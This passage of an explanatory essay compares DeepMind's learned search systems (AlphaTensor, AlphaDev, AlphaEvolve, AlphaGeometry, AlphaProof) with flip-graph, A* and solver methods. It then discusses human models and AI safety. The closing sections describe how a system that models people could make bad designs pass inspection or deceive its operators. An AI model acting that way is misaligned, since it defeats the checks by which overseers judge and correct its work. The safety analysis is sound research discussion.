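| 4×4 by 4×4, modular | 64 | 47 | 47 |
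| 4×4 by 4×5, modular | 80 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5, ordinary | 80 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5, ordinary | 100 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5, modular | 125 | 96 | 97 |
| 5×5 by 5×5, ordinary | 125 | 98 | 97 |

The modular 5×5 row is the only one where AlphaTensor did better. The walk got stuck at 97 multiplications when it started from the schoolbook method. AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication algorithm was in a part of the search space that the walk had missed, and starting from there, the walk reached 95 "within seconds".

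Kauers and Moosbauer also examined whether a 47-multiplication method can work in ordinary arithmetic. Fawzi and colleagues had ruled out conversions that only change signs, but not those in which a 0 becomes a 2. Kauers and Moosbauer used Hensel lifting to try to convert their modular methods to arithmetic modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. In the first step, a 0 may become 0 or 2 and a 1 may become 1 or 3, so the test covers every possible whole-number version. None of their more than 100,000 methods with 47 multiplications passed even this step, so a wider F would not have made any of them work in ordinary arithmetic.

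By the definitions used here, the schoolbook method is a starting solution, which is not allowed under any reading of "tabula rasa". But it adds little human knowledge, since it is just the definition of the product written out term by term. People contributed much more by deciding to search among correct methods instead of half-empty tables. They also chose modular arithmetic, where the lists contain only 0 and 1, so two moves are more likely to share a list.

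### Later walks

Later versions put more human knowledge into the walk. In 2024, Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a step that increases the number of multiplications, so that a walk could leave a dead end. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, describe how the three then worked up to 5×5 matrices. They reduced the 2×2 schoolbook method to seven multiplications, extended the result by one column, searched again, and continued through 3×3 and 4×4 until they reached 94 multiplications for 5×5 in modular arithmetic, without using AlphaTensor's solution. AlphaTensor had also benefited from smaller sizes, but it was not given an order for using them. Kauers and Wood joined the maps for all sizes into one, so that a walk can add or drop a row or column.

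*Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) searched only methods that share a symmetry with Strassen's. If one numbers the outputs by columns instead of rows, rotating the three lists of any move in Strassen's method gives a move in the same method. One move stays the same, and the other six form two groups of three. To preserve this pattern, each flip changes two whole groups of moves. The program therefore makes three flips with the computation of one and has far fewer methods to explore. It found a 5×5 method with 93 multiplications within minutes on a laptop, and a 6×6 method with 153, where the record had been 160, in about half an hour on 160 processor cores. Both also work in ordinary arithmetic.

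Requiring symmetry has drawbacks. For 4×4 matrices, Moosbauer and Poole found no symmetric method with fewer than 49 multiplications, although methods with 47 exist. The symmetric map is also split into separate pieces, so the starting point matters, and they write that finding a good one is mostly trial and error. For 2×2 matrices, only one of the two candidate starting points leads to Strassen's method. For 6×6, they first got stuck at 157, then noticed an unusual pattern in many of the results and rewrote it by hand to save four multiplications. This told them which starting point to use, and the search then reached 153 from there by itself, which shows that a search without any learning can still depend heavily on a person examining its output.

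The newest version mainly adds speed. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) run more than a billion steps per second on one Nvidia H200 chip. Starting from the schoolbook method for 4×4 matrices, all ten of their runs reached 47 multiplications, in 40 seconds on average. They also found a 7×7 method for modular arithmetic with 245 multiplications, three fewer than Perminov's record in *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025). They proved that in modular arithmetic, flips and the step that adds a multiplication can turn any method for square matrices into any other of the same size, so their set of steps excludes no method, unlike F in ordinary arithmetic. The search still needs tuning, because one setting controls how long the program looks for a flip before it adds a multiplication, and every test run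 failed at the lowest value.

AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 of Google's tensor processing units, according to *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears*. Medley and colleagues' search took forty seconds on one H200, but the comparison is unfair to AlphaTensor because the H200 is a much newer chip, AlphaTensor learned every size up to 5×5 in the same run, and Medley and colleagues already knew that 47 multiplications were enough.

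### Handing the equations to a solver

*Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* describes a more direct approach, which uses AlphaTensor's table but not its game. It treats every entry of every list as an unknown that can be −1, 0 or 1, and writes one equation for each cell of the table, 64 of them for 2×2 matrices. A constraint solver, which is a general-purpose program, then looks for values that satisfy all the equations. It tries a value for one unknown, works out what that implies for the others, and backs up when it meets a contradiction.

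The solver typically found a seven-multiplication method for 2×2 matrices in under a second, while AlphaTensor's trained agent took a few minutes. Unlike AlphaTensor, it can also prove that no method exists. It took about seven minutes to show that six multiplications are too few when limited to these three values. (Mathematicians had proved this for all numbers by 1971.) The solver needed extra rules for that proof, to stop it from trying the same moves in a different order or with their signs flipped, and without them it had not finished after two hours. AlphaTensor's designers had exploited the same symmetries.

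But the approach soon reaches its limits. On 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications, none of five attempts with the plain equations succeeded within ten hours. Two of five succeeded within an hour once the researchers imposed the rotation symmetry and limited how many non-zero entries each product and each output could use. They based those limits on known methods. AlphaTensor's demonstrations had at most a similar density of zeros, so the solver arguably received a stronger hint here than AlphaTensor did. The solver found no improvement for 4×4 matrices, which suggests that a good formulation and a general solver are not enough by themselves.

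### Sorting on a notebook

Ullrich and Hack replaced AlphaDev's learning with A* search, a standard method that always extends the partial program with the lowest sum of current length and estimated distance to the goal. The search depends heavily on this estimate, which they wrote by hand, whereas AlphaDev's neural network had to learn one.

Their program tracks what the registers contain for every possible order of the input. Three different numbers have six orders, so there are six arrangements at the start. A finished sorting program turns them all into (1, 2, 3), which leaves one. The number of arrangements left therefore shows how much sorting remains. For example, if the current arrangements are (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), a comparator on the last two positions turns the second into the first and the fourth into the third, which leaves two.

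Several rules discard partial programs early:

- If two programs leave the same contents for every input, the search keeps only one. Ullrich and Hack consider this the most important rule.
- If a program has overwritten the last copy of a number, it can never sort correctly. Copying the second register over the first turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 2, 3, and the 1 is gone.
- For each single arrangement, a table gives the fewest instructions that would sort it. If any arrangement needs more than the program has left, the search gives up on that program.
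- The search drops any program with more than *k* times as many arrangements as the best program one instruction shorter.

The last rule can discard some of the shortest programs, because a program can fall behind during the search and still turn out to be among the shortest. For three items there are 5,602 shortest programs. Setting *k* to 2 keeps all of them, and setting it to 1 keeps 222, which is sufficient if only one is needed. For four items, the search takes 763 seconds with *k* at 2 and 2.4 seconds with *k* at 1.

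The rules used to guide the search are the kind of strategic insights that Sutton wants people to leave out. With only the merging of equivalent programs, A* took 219 seconds to find a program that sorts three items. Using the count of arrangements as a guide reduced this to 1.7 seconds, and combining all the best rules reduced it to 0.1 seconds. Still, Sort 3 is a small enough problem that a plain shortest-first search on one processor core also solved it, in 56 seconds.

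| Items | A* time | AlphaDev time | Programs A* considered | Programs AlphaDev considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 7,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 70,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours | 6 million | 6 million |

The often-quoted factor of a hundred is for five items, and for three items the factor is more than 3,000. DeepMind reported AlphaDev's times itself and measured them on different hardware, and A* had a slightly easier task because its programs start and end with the numbers in registers. None of this would account for gaps this large.

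The last two columns are more favorable to AlphaDev. For three items it went through almost sixty times as many programs as A*, for four about fourteen times as many, and for five the same number. At five items, A* was faster only because it spent less time on each program. By this crude measure, AlphaDev's learned search guidance had caught up with A*'s hand-written guidance on the largest problem both attempted. Ullrich and Hack stopped at five because checking each program on all 720 orders of six items became impractical, while DeepMind's variant with further restrictions and demonstrations went on to eight.

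### What one pruning rule was worth

Mankowitz and colleagues did not report how much their six pruning rules helped. Ullrich and Hack measured the effect of some similar rules, but on a constraint solver instead of a learning agent. The solver took 232 seconds to find a shortest program for sorting three items. Banning two comparisons in a row, which is also one of AlphaDev's rules, cut this to 10 seconds. Also fixing the order in which a comparison names its two registers cut it to 0.9 seconds.

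Adding more rules did not always help. A ban on reading empty registers, another of AlphaDev's rules, pushed the time back up to 54 seconds. A single harmless-looking rule can thus change a solver's running time by a factor of twenty, though these figures may not carry over to AlphaDev because small changes affect solvers unpredictably.

### Shortest, and fastest

Ullrich and Hack searched for two weeks and found that no program with 19 instructions can sort four items. The minimum is 20, or 28 counting the four instructions that load the numbers and the four that store them, which equals the human benchmark. Better learning therefore could not have helped AlphaDev beat the benchmark for sort 4 with these instructions. The proof covers programs built from copies, comparisons and two kinds of conditional move, apparently with one spare register, judging by the size they give for the search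 space.

The search tested programs only on numbers that are all different, on the grounds that the order of equal items does not matter. That isn't quite enough, because a program might write one value to a register after "less" and another after "greater". After a tie it would write neither, and the register could be left holding the wrong value. The lower bound still holds, because a program that handles ties must also handle different numbers, but some of the listed programs might fail on ties.

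They have no such proof for five items, for which they report a shortest length of about 33. AlphaDev's record is 42 instructions, or 32 without the five loads and five stores. If this comparison is right, the last pruning rule, which risked discarding the best program, did discard it, and AlphaDev found it.

AlphaDev's swap move saves an instruction when sorting three items because earlier comparisons make part of a later comparator's work unnecessary. Ullrich and Hack point out that ordinary compiler optimisations cannot remove the spare instruction, because this requires reasoning about what the values mean. They found the same effect with processor instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly. With these, the standard network takes 9, 15 and 27 instructions for three, four and five items, and their search found 8, 15 and 26, again saving one for three items and none for four.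 The saving therefore comes from the logic of sorting networks, and someone who had thought to look inside the comparators could have derived it by hand.

A complete list of the shortest programs also makes it possible to choose among them by measured speed. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 programs for sorting three items. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their test, while AlphaDev's took 6.7 and ranked 1,494th. Inside full sorting routines, the gap shrank to about 4 per cent for quicksort and 6 per cent for mergesort.

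The choice of instructions mattered more. Their best program with minimum and maximum instructions took 4.6 milliseconds. Even the plain human network took 5.3 milliseconds when written with those instructions, faster than every program that either search found with conditional moves. AlphaDev's designers fixed the instruction set in advance, which lost more speed on this test than the search could recover.

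### AlphaEvolve

Flip graphs and A* search use no neural network. DeepMind instead used language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human text and code. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes an early system of this kind, FunSearch, which paired a language model's proposals with code that checked them and found new constructions for a problem in combinatorics. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in May 2025.

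A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and adds an evaluator, code that runs any version and returns a score. DeepMind's Gemini models then read some of the better versions so far and propose edits. The system scores the results, stores the good ones and repeats the cycle.

For matrix multiplication, DeepMind had AlphaEvolve rewrite an optimiser that searches for multiplication methods, rather than asking it for the methods directly. The starting program was a standard optimiser of the older, continuous kind, which works with decimal entries. The evaluator ran each version on several matrix sizes, rounded the entries to whole numbers or halves to make the method exact, and gave higher scores for fewer multiplications. DeepMind also prompted the models in plain English to favour solutions close to such values.

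The result improved the best known method for 14 matrix sizes. The most famous is a 4×4 method with 48 multiplications, the first for ordinary numbers to beat the 49 of Strassen-square. It uses halves and complex numbers (which include the square root of −1), and F excluded both. Applying it recursively gives an exponent of about 2.792, slightly below Strassen's 2.807. A few weeks later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers with a change of coordinates, the same kind of symmetry that AlphaTensor's designers had used for training. Their version needs only fractions and works wherever one can divide by 2. This excludes arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor's record of 47 multiplications still stands.

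| Square matrices | AlphaTensor | Best known | Where the best known came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, modular | 47 | 47 | AlphaTensor, then flip graphs |
| 4×4, ordinary | 49 | 48 | AlphaEvolve |
| 5×5, both | 96 modular, 98 ordinary | 93 | Flip graph with symmetry |
| 6×6, both | Not trained | 153 | Flip graph with symmetry |
| 7×7, modular | Not trained | 245 | Flip graph on a GPU |

AlphaEvolve was not "tabula rasa" even in the loose sense, because its language models were almost certainly trained on text about Strassen's method and many others. People also supplied its starting program, which was a procedure for finding multiplication methods rather than a method itself. Nobody can tell from the result how much the models' training text contributed, because DeepMind could not run them without it.

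### The exponent is 9/4

None of these records determines the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is the smallest power of n that describes the number of operations as n×n matrices grow without limit. The schoolbook method gives 3, and years of theoretical work had lowered the best upper bound to about 2.3713 by 2025. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that on 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The first half of the proof is a method that achieves 9/4, which OpenAI had already published in October and which Shpilka (2026) described on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The second half, given in the November paper, proves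 that no method can do better, and a computer has checked part of it.

The theoretical record for the exponent is a different kind of result from a small explicit algorithm. A method for one fixed size gives only an upper bound on the exponent, and AlphaTensor's 2.778 was well above the theoretical record even in 2022. But an exponent leaves out constant factors. Moosbauer and Poole note that the algorithms behind earlier records would be useful only for matrices of astronomical size, while Strassen's method helps with matrices that people actually multiply.

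The new lower bound is also weak for small matrices. It implies that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^2.25 multiplications, which is 12 for 3×3 matrices, but mathematicians already knew that 3×3 matrices need at least 19. The best known method uses 23, so the smallest possible number is still unknown.

### Did the learning matter?

For the small problems, the case that learning was unnecessary is strong. A random walk reproduces AlphaTensor's best-known modular result in under a minute, and a search without learned guidance finds AlphaDev's sort 3 algorithm in about the same time. Both searches rely on formulations that people chose before applying a network to either problem, tensors for the first and a small instruction set for the second.

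The other methods show that human knowledge can replace the learning in DeepMind's systems, not that the learning did nothing. Ullrich and Hack's count of arrangements serves the same purpose as AlphaDev's value function. The flip removes the need for a value function, because a search that moves only between correct algorithms never has to judge unfinished ones. People had to devise both the count and the flip, and AlphaTensor and AlphaDev got their results without either.

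AlphaTensor was also the first to find a method with 47 multiplications. Strassen-square had stood for over fifty years by then, and Kauers and Moosbauer call the improvement unexpected. The flip needs no mathematics that was unavailable in 1970, but the 47 from a flip graph was published after AlphaTensor's. The order matters because researchers already knew that such a method existed, which makes it much easier to keep a search running.

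Problem size is a weaker argument for reinforcement learning than it was in 2022. AlphaTensor handled every format up to 5×5 with one agent, but flip graph searches have since handled larger square matrices with far less computing power. The argument still has some force in sorting, where AlphaDev reached eight items and Ullrich and Hack's search reached five.

The best remaining argument for learned search is that it can pursue unusual goals, such as speed on a given chip. Flip graph searches count multiplications, and a flip doesn't show whether the new method will run faster. AlphaTensor could learn this from timings, while Medley and colleagues still list a search for hardware-friendly methods as future work. Ullrich and Hack optimise for speed by timing finished programs, which is practical only when the lists to be sorted are short. For lists of four items, their search produced more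 than two million shortest programs, of which they timed 4,000.

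## Why formal domains made human examples unnecessary

Human examples show a learner what counts as a good answer and how people reach one. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev managed without human solutions, probably because they worked in formal domains, fields in which people can write down the rules and the goal exactly and a computer can check any proposed answer. The argument has four premises:

1. People can state the goal exactly, and a machine can check whether an answer meets it.
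2. A machine can compute the consequences of every move cheaply and without error.
3. A machine can score an unfinished attempt.
4. A program can generate practice problems whose answers it already knows.

If all four premises hold, a system can make as many attempts as its computers allow and find out how good each one is, so it has little need for human examples. But AlphaTensor and AlphaDev do not meet the premises equally well, and some of the premises are stronger than the argument needs.

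### When a test is a proof

A method for multiplying 4×4 matrices can be proved correct without trying it on every pair of matrices, which would be impossible in ordinary arithmetic because there are infinitely many pairs. Every method in TensorGame builds its 16 outputs from products of one a and one b, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 such products. The method is correct if each output contains each product the right number of times. That makes 256 × 16 = 4,096 numbers to check, one for each cell of the table, and an empty table means that all of them are right. Fawzi and colleagues can therefore call AlphaTensor's algorithms "provably correct" without writing a separate proof for each.

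The same check also works as a set of tests. Multiplying 256 pairs of matrices, where each matrix contains a single 1, produces the same 4,096 numbers. These tests prove a method correct only because of the form every TensorGame method has. AlphaDev's 13 tests for sort 3 similarly rely on the fact that its programs can only compare and copy numbers.

Unless a set of tests is known to be sufficient, passing it is only evidence that a program is correct. The 26-instruction counterexample that Mankowitz and colleagues published passes every test with zeros and ones, but it turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1. At one step, the program copies the smallest of the first, second and fourth numbers into the register for first place, but only if the third number is at least as large as both the second and the fourth. On 1, 1, 1, 0 this condition holds because the second and third numbers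 are tied, so the program copies the 0. On 4, 3, 2, 1 the third number is smaller than the second, so the program skips the copy. Any four zeros and ones include a tie, and in this program the ties prevent the tests from exposing the mistake.

AlphaDev had no such theorem for VarInt, so a similar error could have passed its 80 tests. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that AlphaDev could also work on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short code. The score would be the number of collisions, cases where two inputs get the same code. A computer can count collisions on a sample of inputs, but this would be a weak test for cryptographic hash functions, which have to withstand people who look for collisions on purpose.

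A correct sorting program stays correct on every processor that can run it, but its speed can't be proved and has to be measured on each one. In Mankowitz and colleagues' tests for the C++ library, AlphaDev's routines made sorting 262,144 decimal numbers about 1.6 per cent faster on an ARM processor and about 1.2 per cent slower on an Intel one.

AlphaDev learned to write faster variable sorts from noisy measurements of speed, and AlphaTensor learned to tailor its algorithms to particular chips in the same way. A noisy score is therefore enough for learning without human examples, as long as a machine can produce it without human judgment. An exact check also guarantees that the final answer is correct.

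### What each attempt costs

TensorGame meets the second premise almost perfectly. A move in the 4×4 game changes at most 4,096 integers, with no randomness or rounding, so the search can predict the resulting position exactly.

AssemblyGame is as predictable as TensorGame, but predicting the result of a move takes more computation. AlphaDev's software had to run the program on every test input to find out what an instruction did. For the larger sorts, a learned model like MuZero's replaced this step during look-ahead, mainly to make the agent faster. The agent could therefore plan without perfect predictions, but it still needed true results from its finished games to learn from.

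Fast evaluation matters more than perfect evaluation. AlphaDev explored up to 12 million programs. If each had required a one-minute laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 23 years. Studying what people have already tried is useful for a learner limited to a few hundred attempts, but AlphaDev could start by trying millions of bad programs.

### How a beginner gets started

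Partial scores and practice problems both help a beginner at a single-player game, who may fail every time and can't learn from those failures if they all look alike. AlphaZero needed neither partial scores nor solved examples in board games, because its opponent was always as weak as it was, so even its early games produced wins as well as losses.

TensorGame and AssemblyGame have no opponent, so their designers had to provide another training signal. AlphaDev's main agent relied on partial credit. Mankowitz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system that first learned from pairs of unoptimised and optimised programs. AlphaDev needed no such pairs, so the fourth premise cannot be a general requirement.

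However, AlphaTensor could not beat the schoolbook method on 4×4 matrices without solved practice problems. AlphaTensor is penalized for an unfinished tensor only at the end of a failed game, whereas AlphaDev's score can change after every instruction. This difference may partly explain why AlphaTensor needed more help, though nobody has tested that explanation.

A weaker version of the argument therefore fits both systems better. They could learn without human examples because a machine could score their answers, each attempt took little compute, and the designers had found a way to distinguish among an untrained system's failures or to train it on solved problems. The last condition depends on human ingenuity as well as on the domain.

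### Geometry without human proofs

If formality alone made human examples unnecessary, systems that prove theorems should not need them either. DeepMind's two best-known theorem provers gave different answers.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, which combines a deduction engine with a language model to prove theorems in plane geometry. The engine applies fixed rules to a diagram until it reaches the desired conclusion or can deduce no new facts. If it gets stuck, the language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, AlphaGeometry adds the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, and the equal angles follow.

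The language model learned to add points by training on problems that a program had generated. The program drew nearly a billion random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. For example, the engine deduced that a line HA is perpendicular to a line BC, using two points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw either line. The program moved D and E from the problem to the solution so that the model would learn to supply them. After removing duplicates, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed extra points.

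Like AlphaTensor's demonstrations, these examples are easy to generate but hard to solve. They contain no human proofs, but people wrote the deduction rules and the list of constructions the program used to draw its diagrams. The list includes named points such as the centroid, where the lines from a triangle's corners to the midpoints of the opposite sides meet. Trinh and colleagues credit such constructions with helping the program rediscover known theorems. The list therefore reflects some human judgement about which points are interesting.

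AlphaGeometry was tested on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for top school students. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) later tried the same problems without any neural network in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. The table compares ways of choosing the extra points.

| Source of extra points | Problems solved out of 30 |
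|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| GPT-4, a general language model | 15 |
| Rules of thumb from earlier research | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |
| Random choice (Duan and colleagues) | 25 |
| New rules of thumb (Duan and colleagues) | 28 |

Examples from people are not necessarily better training data than examples from a program. GPT-4, which had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, helped the engine solve only one more problem than it solved alone. AlphaGeometry's much smaller model, trained only on generated problems, helped it solve eleven more.

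Choosing points at random did as well as AlphaGeometry, much as random walks later matched AlphaTensor on 4×4 matrices. The comparison is uneven, because Duan and colleagues also built a deduction engine that was about twenty times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could detect when two differently named points were the same. But the result suggests that much of the success came from the formal engine.

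Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 announced proofs is wrong, which would reduce its score to 24. The reliability of a machine check depends on the checking program and the rules that people wrote for it.

### AlphaProof and its human material

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language whose kernel, a small core program, checks every step. Each move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. As in TensorGame, each move carries a one-point penalty, which encourages short solutions.

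AlphaProof's checking was stricter than AlphaGeometry's. When a proof split into several parts, the training software temporarily closed all but one with a private axiom so that the agent could work on each part separately. Because such an axiom can "prove" anything, Hubert and colleagues ran every finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

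AlphaProof thus had an exact goal and a simulator that made no mistakes, yet it learned from far more human material than AlphaGeometry.

| Training material | AlphaGeometry | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| General text | None | About 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) of code and mathematics |
| Human proofs | None | About 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Practice problems | 100 million random theorems, with proofs | About 80 million formal versions of 1 million problems in ordinary language, without proofs |

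One reason is how easily each system can find a valid move. Every move in TensorGame is legal, even if it is useless, and AlphaGeometry's model chooses from a limited set of constructions. But a Lean tactic is text, and a random string of characters is hardly ever valid. Hubert and colleagues used general text and Mathlib proofs to teach the network Lean's grammar and some typical steps before it began learning by trial and error.

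AlphaProof needed a large and varied supply of statements to prove, because mathematics has no equivalent of the starting position in chess, from which self-play can reach every other position. A version of Gemini translated problems from ordinary language into Lean, often producing many versions of the same problem. Wrong translations were useful too, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any valid formal statement. The problems therefore determined which topics AlphaProof worked on without giving it any solutions.

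AlphaProof also received no partial credit. Hubert and colleagues discarded its failed attempts, so it could learn only from problems it proved or disproved. A network that began by producing random text would have had almost nothing to learn from. Even late in training, a tenth of each batch came from the Mathlib proofs.

None of this proves that the human material was necessary. In Hubert and colleagues' reported results, trial and error always begins with a network already trained on human proofs, so the results cannot show how far trial and error would have got without them. Trinh and colleagues believe that their method could work in other fields, but it would need formal definitions, a generator of random starting facts, a deduction engine, and a way to trace conclusions back to their causes. They warn that building these takes deep expertise, and that the formal treatment of some fields,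 such as combinatorics, is still at an early stage.

Formality permits learning without human examples but doesn't guarantee it. People can replace human proofs with generated ones where they know how to build a good generator, as in geometry. In broader areas of mathematics, Hubert and colleagues took the initial knowledge from people, then used reinforcement learning to build on it. AlphaEvolve's designers similarly used language models trained on human text to search for algorithms.

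### Goals that only people can judge

The argument's first premise is false when the goal is a human judgement, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a summary helpful or a joke funny. A developer can ask people for ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect, or train a second model to predict the ratings, in which case the second model contains a model of the raters.

Planning a city's public transport is a mixed case because only parts of the goal are easy to measure. A computer can calculate a network's cost or average waiting time, but a formula made from such numbers will probably leave out something residents care about. The second premise also fails, because computing the effects of a new bus line requires a model of how passengers will change their journeys, even if the goal is settled.

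Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Hubert and colleagues list mathematical taste, interestingness and beauty among the open problems for systems like theirs. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev did not need to judge which goals were worthwhile, because people had already decided that faster matrix multiplication and sorting were worth having.

### Human priors and human models

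A human prior differs from a human model, which is information about people, such as what they want, what they approve of or how they think. AlphaTensor contains many priors about tensors but nothing that would help it predict a person's behaviour. The designers of a general language model may build in very little about any particular task, but its training text is full of information about people. A system closer to a blank slate in Sutton's sense, built with general methods and large amounts of data, can therefore have a more detailed human model.

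This matters for safety. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into advanced AI systems that do not model people. Their main argument is that people can judge the work of such systems more reliably by inspecting it. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city and the people who inspect the design like it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, their approval is good evidence that the design works. If it also knows what people find convincing, the design may merely look good.

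Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 100 designs are good, and that every good design passes inspection along with one in ten bad ones. Then 50 good designs and 5 bad ones pass, so a design that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being good. If the system has learned what convinces the inspectors and nine in ten bad designs pass, then 45 bad designs pass along with the 50 good ones. The chance falls to 53 per cent, so the inspectors learn much less from the same work.

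Kumar and Garrabrant accept that leaving out human models does not fully remove this problem. If developers keep rejecting designs that look bad and adjusting the system, they may eventually select one whose mistakes they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it applies only when people inspect a result, whereas a system with a human model can optimize for approval throughout its search.

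They also worry about programming errors. If someone accidentally reversed the sign of AlphaTensor's reward, the agent would try to use up all its moves and leave the table as complicated as possible. The same error in a system that represents human preferences might make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. A detailed model of people would also help a faulty system deceive its operators. If a system correctly represents what people value and tries to protect it, a hostile party could pressure the system by threatening those things.

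Two further concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. A system that predicts people, who pursue goals, might also develop internal parts with their own goals, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk. They do not consider their arguments decisive. Leaving out human models also makes supervision harder, since a system that learns from people's corrections to its reasoning will probably learn something about those people.

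### What the two systems contain about people

Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. By this standard, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev both contain some information about people. AlphaTensor's allowed numbers reflect a preference for small whole numbers, and its list of matrix sizes reflects what its designers found interesting and feasible. When it learned from running times, it also learned something about the chips and compilers people had built.

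AlphaDev's tasks show slightly more human influence than AlphaTensor's. AlphaDev's instructions come from a processor that engineers designed, and the fixed sorts match routines in a library that programmers use. The test inputs for VarInt reflect common uses of the data format, so they also contain a little information about what people store.

None of this amounts to a useful model of people. A very capable reasoner might infer from it that someone likes small numbers and wants short programs, but not what would persuade, frighten or harm that person. This would be true even if the demonstrations for AlphaDev's larger sorts, whose origin is unexplained, came from human sorting networks, because the system would have learned from them only how people arrange comparisons.

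The output of both systems could also be checked without relying on human approval. Understanding human psychology could not help an incorrect multiplication method pass the check of 4,096 cells. A formal check gives the same protection when a system does have a model of humans, as AlphaEvolve does, but it covers only the answer, not the system's other behavior. A flaw in the checking software could also still let a wrong answer through.

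### How many tasks can do without human models?

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise the main objection, which is that it is unclear how to put a system without a human model to good use. They give the example of a theorem prover. Even if it were superhuman, people could not learn from it how to bring about a good future, and giving everyone access to it would not obviously lead to one.

Such systems can still be useful on a smaller scale, as AlphaDev's sorting routines went into a widely used library. But few tasks have a complete formal statement, even in mathematics. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original AlphaGeometry's language could express only 66 per cent of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. An extended version of the language covers 88 per cent. The rest involve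 solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unlimited number of points.

Someone also has to translate each task into formal language, and automating this step tends to bring back human examples. Chervonyi and colleagues gave Gemini several dozen human translations and asked it to translate new geometry problems. It succeeded on 33 of the 44 that their formal language could express. AlphaProof's translator, also based on Gemini, correctly translated 60 per cent of a sample of 50 IMO problems on its first attempt. For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems for AlphaProof by hand.

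Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how a machine could turn a vaguely defined task into a correct specification without modelling the people who set it. One partial solution is to separate specifying the task from solving it. A model trained on human text proposes a formal statement, a person checks it, and a system without a human model looks for the answer. This can work for a theorem or a sorting routine, whose formal statement is short enough for an expert to read and compare with the original task. For a city's transport system, nobody knows how to write a formal statement that includes everything residents care about.
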